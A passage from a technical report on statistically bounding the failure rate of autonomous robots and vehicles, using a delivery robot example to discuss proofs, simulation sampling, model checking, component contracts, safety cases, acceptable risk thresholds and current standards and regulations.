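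The proof may still tighten the provable limit on the mismatch between simulation and reality. Suppose simulated pedestrians walk slightly too fast, so almost every ordinary crossing differs a little from a real one. The total variation distance over all crossings could then be close to 1. If the proof covers the ordinary crossings, the developer only has to compare the 10% outside Ω, and the relevant distance can't be more than 0.1. That limit is still 10,000 times the threshold.

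The claim about sampling error is true on average but not for every sample. Drawing runs only from outside Ω divides the variance of the estimate by about ten when w is 10%. He and his colleagues also try to prove that the error itself is always smaller. Suppose the true failure rate is 5 in a million, and the developer samples 200,000 crossings from everywhere and another 200,000 from outside Ω. The test that samples from everywhere has a 37% chance of exactly one failure, which gives the true rate. The test outside Ω gives the true rate only if it has exactly 10 failures, which has a 1 in 8 chance. So the test outside Ω does worse in at least about a third of such comparisons. This does little practical harm, since a confidence limit already allows for unlucky samples.

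### Thirty thousand runs instead of 300,000

With w at 10%, the delivery robot meets its threshold if it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the crossings outside Ω. By the rule of three, the developer can show this at 95% confidence with about 30,000 failure-free runs. Without the proof, the developer would need 300,000.

The proof reduces the number of test crossings only where the developer can skip those inside Ω. On a real street, nine crossings in ten belong to Ω, so the robot has to make 300,000 crossings to collect 30,000 outside it, as many as it would need without the proof. In a simulator, the developer can leave out the crossings inside Ω, and at a test site, they can stage only the difficult ones.

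The 90% figure for the proof's coverage also needs evidence. If the proof covers 80% of crossings, the same 30,000 runs support a limit of only 2 in 100,000, twice the threshold. A small error in w matters little, since a w of 11% instead of 10% raises the limit from 1 to 1.1 in 100,000. Crossings outside Ω aren't rare, so fairly few recordings are enough to estimate w. If 170 of 2,000 recorded crossings lie outside Ω, w is below 10% with 97.5% confidence. The recordings must also show which crossings belong to Ω. A camera on a lamp post can record how fast people walk and where they came into view, but not whether the robot's brakes would have managed 2 metres per second squared on that surface.

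The limits on w and q can each be wrong, and their error probabilities add up. If k limits have error probabilities α₁ to αₖ, then

$$P(\text{all limits hold})\ \ge\ 1-(\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_k)$$

For 95% confidence overall, the developer could set each of the two limits at 97.5% confidence, which raises the number of runs needed from 30,000 to about 37,000. An argument with ten limits at 95% each guarantees only 50% confidence overall. Raising that to 95% requires 99.5% for each limit, which takes 77% more runs than 95% does in a test without failures. These overall confidence levels hold even if a single cause makes several limits wrong at once.

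The limits on the failure rates are added separately from the chances that each limit is wrong. If one limit is 4 in a million and another is 3 in a million, both at 95% confidence, together they support a limit of 7 in a million at 90% confidence.

### A Markov chain with a camera in it

Engineers can sometimes calculate the failure rate instead of estimating it from samples. In probabilistic model checking, they describe the robot and its surroundings as a set of states, with a probability for each move from one state to another. A program such as PRISM, which is widely used, then calculates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

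Suppose a pedestrian is in the robot's path on 1 crossing in 10, and the camera misses 1 in 1,000 of them at first. A fifth of a second later, there is an 80% chance that it has now spotted the pedestrian in time, a 10% chance that the crossing has become unsafe, and a 10% chance that it is still missing them, in which case the same odds apply again. If x is the probability that a missed pedestrian leads to an unsafe crossing, then

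$$x=0.1+0.1\,x\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=\tfrac19$$

The failure rate is 0.1 × 0.001 × 1/9, or 1.1 in 100,000, just over the threshold. The same calculation in reverse shows that the robot would pass if the camera at first missed fewer than 9 pedestrians in 10,000.

PRISM sets up one such equation for each state and solves them together. It can also sample scenarios, as He and colleagues describe, but its usual answer comes from the equations and so has no sampling error. Some moves can be left open instead of being given probabilities, which turns the Markov chain into a Markov decision process. PRISM then finds the choices that make failure most likely, which suits the case of a teenager trying to trick the robot. If there are too many states to solve for, statistical model checking runs many random simulations of the model and applies the Clopper–Pearson or Hoeffding bound to the number of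 failures.

The 80% and the two 10% figures are hard to obtain. If the camera missed the pedestrian because of low sun, it will probably miss them again a fifth of a second later. If the chance of spotting them is then 10% and the chance of another miss is 80%, x rises to one half and the failure rate to 5 in 100,000, even though the chance of the first miss is unchanged. Measuring these probabilities requires recordings of what happens after a miss. Since a miss occurs on 1 crossing in 10,000, collecting 1,000 of them takes 10 million crossings. An engineer can model misses in low sun as a separate state, but each new state needs its own probabilities.

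He and colleagues consider a complete model of this kind infeasible for robots in open surroundings, and think a simplified one would either miss unusual cases or be too cautious. They also criticize quantitative risk assessment, an older method in which engineers list possible disturbances, diagram how each could lead to an accident, and estimate the probabilities from experience and expert judgement. Different experts can reach different results. He and colleagues think sampling from a realistic simulator is more objective. This relies less on guessed numbers, but somebody still has to judge whether the simulator is realistic.

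### Contracts between components

Engineers can also divide the robot into components and write a contract for each one. The contract states what the component guarantees if a given assumption holds. In the earlier example of a planner that relies on a vision system, locating every pedestrian to within 20 centimetres is the vision system's guarantee and the planner's assumption.

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois developed perception contracts for vehicles that steer by learned vision. They assume that the vehicle would be safe with perfect perception, and work out how much perception error its controls can tolerate. They then test how reliably the neural network stays within that error. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with a bad speedometer. A driver who knows it is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour can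 avoid speeding by staying 5 below the limit. The delivery robot would likewise start braking 20 centimetres earlier.

The group used the method to prove the safety of a lane-keeping system and an aircraft landing system. In January 2024, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method for landing drones on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aircraft. Dragos Margineantu of Boeing told Quanta Magazine that one of the biggest challenges is knowing how uncertain the estimates are, since most errors come from things people only think they know.

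### Braking behind a car and flying along a wall

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that combines contracts, proofs and tests into a single bound. Users describe the machine's surroundings in Scenic, a programming language for random scenarios. They can support each contract with simulated tests, a proof that the proof checker Lean 4 accepts, or an assumption, such as a manufacturer's guarantee. If one component keeps its contract with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, both do so with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1.

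Their first example is a simulated car that must stay more than 5 metres behind another. The car takes the median of three distance measurements, from a radar, a laser and a camera. They assumed that the radar is accurate to within 10 centimetres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate in clear weather. If both conditions hold, two of the three measurements are accurate, so the median is too, whatever the camera reports. This proof covers 35% of the scenarios. They also proved that the safety filter always brakes fully when the measured distance is too short. They assumed that the speedometer is accurate and that full braking works as specified with a probability of at least 99%. They had to use simulation to find how often the median was accurate in the other 65% of scenarios.

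The second example is a simulated drone that inspects a wall in windy weather. It must never come within 1 metre of the wall or the floor, but must move closer when it is far away. It estimates its position in two ways, from satellite signals and by tracking its movement with a camera. Vin and colleagues assumed that both estimates are accurate to within 30 centimetres when satellite reception is good and the wind is light, and that the drone follows its commands closely enough in light wind. They used these assumptions to prove that the drone obeys its rules in those conditions, which make up 53% of the scenarios, and tested the whole drone in the rest.

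For each example, they compared the result with eight hours of simulation that didn't use the proof about the sensors:

| | Braking car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that need no simulation | 35% | 53% |
| Simulations without the proof | 4,153 | 1,752 |
| Simulations with the proof | 4,177 | 1,738 |
| Proven success rate without the proof | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Proven success rate with the proof | 94.59% | 99.81% |
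| Confidence level | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The drone's result matches the formula wq. The drone never failed in simulation, with or without the proof, and testing only 47% of the scenarios cut the upper limit on its failure rate from 0.39% to 0.19%. That is still nearly 200 times the delivery robot's threshold of 1 in 100,000. At the same simulation speed, reaching that threshold would take about two months with the proof and over four months without it.

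Vin and colleagues also avoid having to estimate the weight w separately, at least in simulation. Their program draws each scenario from the full range and checks whether the proof covers it. If so, the program counts the scenario as a success without simulating it. To certify the delivery robot, the developer would draw 300,000 crossings, skip about 270,000 and simulate the other 30,000. However, the program must be able to tell from the start of a scenario whether the proof applies. It could do so if Ω depended only on the weather and the width of the road, but not if Ω depended on whether a pedestrian would later start running.

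The braking result is harder to believe. Vin and colleagues report that 15 minutes of simulation with the proof gave a better bound than eight hours without it. Skipping 35% of scenarios should cut the simulation time by about a third, not by 97%. Most of the bound's improvement, from 91.55% to 94.59%, comes from a lower observed failure rate, which a proof shouldn't change on average. Without the proof, the distance measurement broke its contract in 220 of 3,594 valid runs, or 6.1%. With the proof, it did so in 197 of 5,519, or 3.6%, counting the skipped scenarios as successes. Both figures estimate the same probability, and the odds of them differing this much by chance are less than one in a million. Perhaps the simulated sensors sometimes break the guarantees that the proof assumes, or perhaps the two tests differed in some other way.

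The braking test without the proof also tested only part of the car. It checked whether the measured distance stayed within 10 centimetres of the true one and relied on the same assumption about the brakes. A measurement that is 15 centimetres off counts as a failure even when the other car is far away and nobody is in danger, so the car may keep a safe distance far more often than either bound suggests.

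Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the car by hand, which took significant time, while Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Using Claude Code doesn't weaken the guarantee, because Lean checks every step and ScenicProver itself generates the statements to prove. The guarantee still depends on assumptions about the sensors, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. As with a safety filter, though, a developer who retrains the vision network only has to repeat the tests that involve vision.

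### When two components fail together

If any one of several failures is enough to cause an accident, it hardly matters whether they are independent. Two components that each fail 1 time in 1,000 cause trouble 1.999 times in 1,000 if they are independent and at most 2 times in 1,000 if they aren't. Redundant components are different, because an accident requires both to fail. The camera and laser scanner that each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 both miss only 1 in a million if their misses are independent, but very little dependence is enough to spoil this figure. If each misses a share p of pedestrians and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss a share

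$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

With p = 1 in 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.01, that comes to 11 in a million. If each crossing has one pedestrian and every such miss makes the crossing unsafe, the delivery robot no longer meets its threshold.

An engineer who knows nothing about the dependence can still calculate a limit. If events A and B have probabilities a and b, then

$$P(A\text{ and }B)\le\min(a,b),\qquad P(A\text{ or }B)\le a+b$$

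These are called Fréchet bounds. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the risk that a software agent leaks confidential data. In its example, one file has a 90% chance of being confidential, and the tool that should remove the confidential parts has a 10% chance of failing. The agent then adds a second file, which has a 20% chance of being confidential. If all three events are independent, the probability of a leak is 27.2%. In the worst case, the tool fails only when the first file is confidential and the second is not, so the probability of a leak is 10% + 20% = 30%.

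For a more complicated system, a computer can search for the worst case. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a variable for the probability of each combination of events, require the variables to agree with the known probabilities of the single events, and maximise the total probability of the unsafe combinations. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem, but it needs over a million variables for 20 events. Their faster version tracks only how often each event and each pair of events occurs, which takes 231 numbers for 20 events. Its limit may be higher than the true worst case but never lower.

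For the camera and the scanner, the worst case of 1 in 1,000 is too high to be useful, so the developer needs evidence of how often both sensors miss the same pedestrian. If the scanner detects all of 299 pedestrians whom the camera misses, then at 95% confidence it misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the pedestrians the camera misses, and both sensors together miss fewer than 1 in 100,000 of all pedestrians. The camera would have to encounter about 300,000 pedestrians to miss 299. Staging the misses is quicker, but they need to include fog, darkness and anything else that might affect both sensors.

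Outside the conditions covered by their proofs, Vin and colleagues tested the combined output of several sensors, so they did not have to assume that the sensors fail independently. But in a simulation, sensors fail together only if someone has programmed them to.

A second copy of the same network is a poor backup, since it will usually make the same mistake on the same image. *open questions in physical ai safety* points out that a whole fleet of robots with the same weights can likewise fail in the same way at the same moment. A bound on the average failure rate doesn't rule this out, and would still hold if most of a fleet's unsafe crossings in a year happened on one foggy evening.

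### Writing the world down or sampling it

Every combined bound needs some model of the robot's surroundings, and researchers disagree about what kind. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues argue for explicit models. They propose three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in that model. The result may be a proof of safety or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The model should include every effect that matters to the specification and be conservative where possible, but it doesn't have to describe the whole world.

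He and colleagues find explicit models too cautious. They would rather learn a model from data, for example with generative AI, and sample scenarios from it, so that nobody has to write down how pedestrians behave. But their own framework relies on explicit assumptions inside Ω, so the disagreement is about the scenarios outside Ω.

An explicit model can cover things that nobody thought of. If the filter assumes only that nothing approaches faster than 6 metres per second, it also protects a skateboarder towed by a dog, provided the skateboarder stays within that speed and the sensors detect them. A model trained on recordings that contain no such skateboarder may never generate one, and the developer won't notice the omission. The drawback of the explicit assumption is that the robot waits at the kerb for anyone who could conceivably run at it. It therefore makes sense to use explicit limits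 for simple physical quantities, such as speed and braking, and sampled models for habits, such as how often people step out while looking at a phone.

Sceptics doubt that anyone can show that either kind of model matches reality. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that some proposals for verified AI would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He favours using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Other critics add that even with a complete set of physical laws, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove much.

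This objection is more serious for some specifications than for others. To prove that a robot slows down near pedestrians, engineers need a model of measurable quantities such as distances, speeds and braking. They need to know how fast a pedestrian can move, but not why she turns round. A proof that a laboratory robot never makes anyone ill would need a model of which cultures are dangerous, how they spread and who opens the fridge where they are kept.

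## Safety cases, standards and the choice of an acceptable failure rate

A safety case is a written argument that a machine is safe enough for a stated use. It sets out the proofs, test results and assumptions that somebody must judge before a robot goes into service. It consists of claims, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. Engineers often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Abeywickrama and colleagues use this notation for their nuclear inspection robot.

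### A safety case for the delivery robot

The main claim is that fewer than 1 crossing in 100,000 will be unsafe in the district where the robot works. These claims might support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Number or judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| The list of hazards is complete | Hazard analysis, injury records, incident reports | Mostly judgement |
| No crossing in Ω is unsafe | The braking calculation | Proof, if its assumptions hold |
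| Fewer than 4 in a million simulated crossings are unsafe | Simulated runs outside Ω, recordings that show how common those crossings are | Number |
| The real robot's differences from the simulated one add at most 2 in a million | Trials at a test site | Number, if there are enough trials |
| Real pedestrians' differences from simulated ones add at most 3 in a million | Recordings of people near robots | Number for recorded behaviour, otherwise judgement |
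| Nothing relevant has changed since the tests | Monitors, comparison of software versions | Partly a number |

As before, the three limits add up to 9 in a million, under the threshold of 10. The judgements are easy to forget because they don't appear in this sum. If the stationary robot trips someone on 2 crossings in a million and nobody listed that hazard, the true rate of harm could be 11 in a million even though all three limits are correct.

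Incident reports can give the claim about the hazard list some numerical support. Suppose operators have filed 200 reports, and 6 of them each describe a kind of incident that appears in no other report. About 6 in 200 future incidents, or 3%, will then be of a kind that nobody has reported yet, according to a formula that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, and it leaves out any harm that people don't notice.

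A safety case can also be badly wrong. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that it was full of errors and had missed key dangers. Those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Software updates add to the work. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey which found that engineers maintain safety cases mostly by hand, at high cost and with many errors. Their program rewrites the affected part of the argument whenever the results of a probabilistic model change. They also propose sorting claims into valid, invalid and uncertain after each update, and estimating in advance what it would cost to replace each piece of evidence. These methods would help a developer who releases software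 every fortnight, but someone still has to judge whether the hazard list fits the new version.

### One number for the whole case

Some researchers want to calculate how much confidence the whole safety case deserves, and Abeywickrama and colleagues mention three ways to do it. Bayesian networks give each claim a probability that depends on the claims below it. Dempster–Shafer theory keeps evidence against a claim separate from a lack of evidence. Baconian methods count how many of the known reasons for doubt the developer has dealt with. The paper proposes a system that sends a claim back for review if its score drops below a set level, such as 0.95.

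Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues support this kind of formal treatment. One argument for it is that somebody will decide whether to release the robot anyway, and a number makes the reasons for that decision easier to examine. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA disagreed in a 2017 review of the proposed methods. They found little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice, and showed that the methods can produce implausible results.

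Suppose a safety case needs ten claims to be true, and an assessor is 99% sure of each of nine but only 50% sure of the tenth, that the hazard list is complete. The probability that all ten are true is 46% if the doubts are independent, and 41% in the worst case. Averaging the ten confidence levels gives 94%, but this is the wrong calculation because the case needs every claim to be true. Even the right calculation depends heavily on the 50%, which is a guess.

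The critics are right that such a number shouldn't decide whether a robot goes into service, but a developer can still use it to choose what to work on. Raising confidence in the nine well-supported claims from 99% to 99.9% improves the worst case only from 41% to 49%, while raising confidence in the hazard list from 50% to 90% improves it to 81%.

### Where the threshold comes from

This report has so far assumed the delivery robot's threshold of 1 in 100,000. ISO 21448, the standard with the example about false braking, lists several principles for choosing such a figure. Betschinske and colleagues describe these principles, which lead to quite different results.

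British safety law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means reducing it until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose the robot fails on 8 crossings in a million, and a better camera for $200 would cut this to 5. At 50 crossings a day for five years, the camera would prevent 0.27 unsafe crossings per robot, at about $730 each. Unless that is grossly more than preventing an unsafe crossing is worth, the developer has to fit the camera, even though the robot's failure rate is already below the threshold θ. Proving that the failure rate is below θ is therefore not enough to satisfy ALARP.

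Another principle is that a new system must be at least as good as the one it replaces. French engineers call this GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*. The acceptable failure rate then depends on the system chosen for comparison, so a robot that replaces couriers on bicycles may get a looser threshold than one that replaces couriers on foot.

A positive risk balance means the machine prevents more harm than it causes. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made this a condition for approval in 2017. Betschinske and colleagues think the braking example in ISO 21448 follows the same idea, since it allows no more false brakings than there are rear-end collisions caused by people. But they point out that automatic braking can't prevent all those collisions. If it prevents 40% of them, the limit on false braking should be 2.5 times stricter, and the required test drive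 grows from 6 million kilometres to 15 million.

The minimal endogenous mortality principle starts from the death rate of the healthiest age group, about 2 in 10,000 a year. A European railway standard that uses it lets a new technology add at most a twentieth of that rate, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. To apply this limit to the delivery robot, the developer would need to know what fraction of unsafe crossings are fatal.

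### The figures in use

The best-known acceptable failure rate is aviation's 1 in a billion per flight hour. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the American aviation regulator (FAA), applies it to each catastrophic failure condition, which normally means one that kills two or more people. According to the guidance, British officials working on Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about 1 per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. That left 1 in 10 million for all system failures. They later assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and divided the allowance equally, which gave 1 in a billion for each.

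The 10⁻⁹ limit applies to one kind of failure, while residual risk covers all of them. For a delivery robot with 100 hazards, dividing its threshold by 100 gives the equivalent limit for each hazard, 1 in 10 million crossings. The FAA adds that its numbers are not targets for the accident rate and apply only to hazards that can be treated statistically.

He and colleagues take their figure for self-driving cars, 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", from a survey, and describe it as a crash rate that half the respondents would accept. But according to Claims Journal (2018), the survey asked about deaths. Its 499 respondents were a convenience sample from Tianjin, China, and half of them answered questions about human-driven cars instead.

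Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, derived two limits from survey answers. Respondents would tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, while half of them hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's. ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride* applies the first limit to the worldwide rate of 17.4 road deaths per 100,000 people and gets three to five deaths per 100,000. The figure that He and colleagues use equals 0.05 per 100,000, which is 60 to 100 times stricter than that. The survey researchers call their results "not conclusive" in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*.

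A rate per population is also hard to test, because it depends on how much people drive. If traffic amounts to 10,000 miles per person per year, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ equals one death per 20 billion miles. Showing this at 95% confidence by driving alone would take 60 billion miles without a death, which Waymo would need 300 years to drive at its pace in the first half of 2026.

He and colleagues give a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects, citing an article by Howe and Liu on the reliability of robotic manipulation. At that rate, a robot that handles 1,000 items an hour would fail once every ten hours. That may be acceptable if a failure means a dropped parcel, but hardly if it means a crushed finger, so the figure is not a general safety threshold for robots.

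### When the same people bear the risk

Even if all situations are equally dangerous, some people meet the robots far more often than others do, whether or not they order parcels. Suppose every crossing has exactly the accepted failure rate. Someone who lives next to the depot and meets a robot 20 times a day has about a 7% chance of being involved in an unsafe crossing each year, compared with 0.05% for someone who meets one robot a week.

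A positive risk balance can similarly hide an increase in risk to one group. If a driverless fleet prevents 100 deaths a year among people in cars and causes 20 more among cyclists, the balance is 80 lives saved, but cyclists have good reason to object. British regulators address this by also considering the risk to the most exposed person. The Health and Safety Executive generally regards a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for any member of the public, whatever the benefits to others.

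An average is a sensible limit on total harm, but it needs a second limit on the risk to particular groups. For the robot, the operator might require that no listed group of pedestrians faces more than ten times the accepted average. Showing this for wheelchair users takes about 30,000 failure-free crossings with them, which is feasible at a test site. The operator can also reduce the neighbour's risk directly by sending the robots out along different streets.

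### What the standards require

No major road-vehicle standard treats a statistical bound as sufficient:

| Standard | Edition | What it requires | Role of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Control of hazards from faulty electronics and software, with a safety case | Targets for random hardware failures only |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Control of hazards that arise without a fault, such as a camera misreading a scene | One part of the argument |
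| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Safety requirements, suitable data and an assurance argument for AI components | Possible evidence |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 | Design, verification and validation of automated driving systems | Possible evidence |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | A safety case for the whole autonomous product, with independent assessment | Possible evidence, with no set pass mark |

For the most critical functions, ISO 26262 sets a strict target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. This target does not cover a neural network mistaking a child for a shadow, because that mistake can happen when all the hardware is working correctly.

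ISO 21448 comes closest to the claim that the residual risk is below θ. The developer sets an acceptance criterion, which is the highest acceptable rate of harm, and derives a validation target from it, such as a distance to drive without a failure. Besides meeting the target, the developer must analyse hazards, look for conditions that trigger them, and test both known dangerous scenarios and unknown ones. Reviewers weigh all of this evidence before recommending release, and monitoring continues afterwards.

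Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, which suggested that a car that drives itself but may ask a person to take over needs about as much road testing as today's driver-assistance systems. They point out that deriving the test distance from the risk, as is done for those simpler systems, gives an impractically long drive. The draft's suggestion keeps testing affordable, but it doesn't show that the car is safe enough.

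### What regulators accept

In the European Union, driverless vehicles need type approval under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The manufacturer chooses an acceptance criterion and justifies it, and a footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative value. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is one death per 300 million miles. Showing that a vehicle meets this rate by driving alone would take 900 million miles without a death, over three times Waymo's total to June 2026. The regulation doesn't require that much driving. The approval authority also examines the safety concept, audits the manufacturer's safety management and tests the vehicle.

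Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", but the Act gives no numerical target. Without a crash rate for such drivers, choosing a value for θ that reflects this standard will require a good deal of judgement.

Levy and Perl argue that no major framework for regulating AI defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. This is a fair description of general laws such as the EU's AI Act, though the footnote on driverless vehicles is an exception. They present aviation as the model, but the FAA says that meeting its numbers provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, the FAA accepts a disciplined development process as a way to limit errors. It also considers assigning probabilities to mistakes by crew and mechanics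 infeasible at present.

Aviation has another rule that a statistical bound can't satisfy. Designers must assume that any single component fails during a flight, however unlikely, and the aircraft must survive. The FAA treats several failures as one if nobody can show that they are independent. Two copies of the same neural network would probably count as one component under this rule, so an aircraft could not depend on them alone even if each had a proven failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

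European rules for machine learning in aircraft are still proposals. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) insists that AI must not lower safety expectations. It wants evidence that the training data represent the conditions of use, that the model is robust, and that someone will monitor it in service. It also wants a clear link to the aircraft's overall safety assessment. The paper sets no failure rate for a learned component.

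EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 that should maintain the current level of safety, according to its consultation page. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported plans for a second proposal in 2026 to fit them into the rules for particular areas of aviation. Separate draft guidance from June 2026 covers reinforcement learning and operations without a person present, and was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

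The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which covers robots, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and requires autonomous mobile machines to let a supervisor stop them remotely. It sets no acceptable failure rate. It also leaves unclear whether a network counts as "self-evolving" if the developer stops training it before sale, as with a pedestrian detector that changes only through updates.

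### How Waymo decides to release a version

Waymo has published the structure of its safety case and many of its methods, but not the complete case with all its evidence. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023) describes the structure. The main claim is that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The argument covers hazards from the vehicle's design, from the way it drives and from its operation in service, and includes a separate assessment of how credible the reasoning and evidence are.

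In 2020, Webb and colleagues at Waymo described the methods the company uses to decide whether to release new driving software. Hazard analysis helps define what counts as a failure. Scenario tests check how the car responds to known dangers. Simulated deployments run the new software through realistic traffic to estimate its crash rate. Driving on public roads supplies real data, mostly from earlier versions of the software. These methods are tests and reviews, not proofs about the neural networks, and Waymo's own safety board weighs the results together.

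American federal law lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal agency has to approve the safety case before a release. Outside review comes from states that require permits and from journals that assess papers on Waymo's methods and crash record. Since 2021, federal regulators have required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Other researchers can use these reports to check Waymo's comparison with human drivers, but only for versions already on the road.
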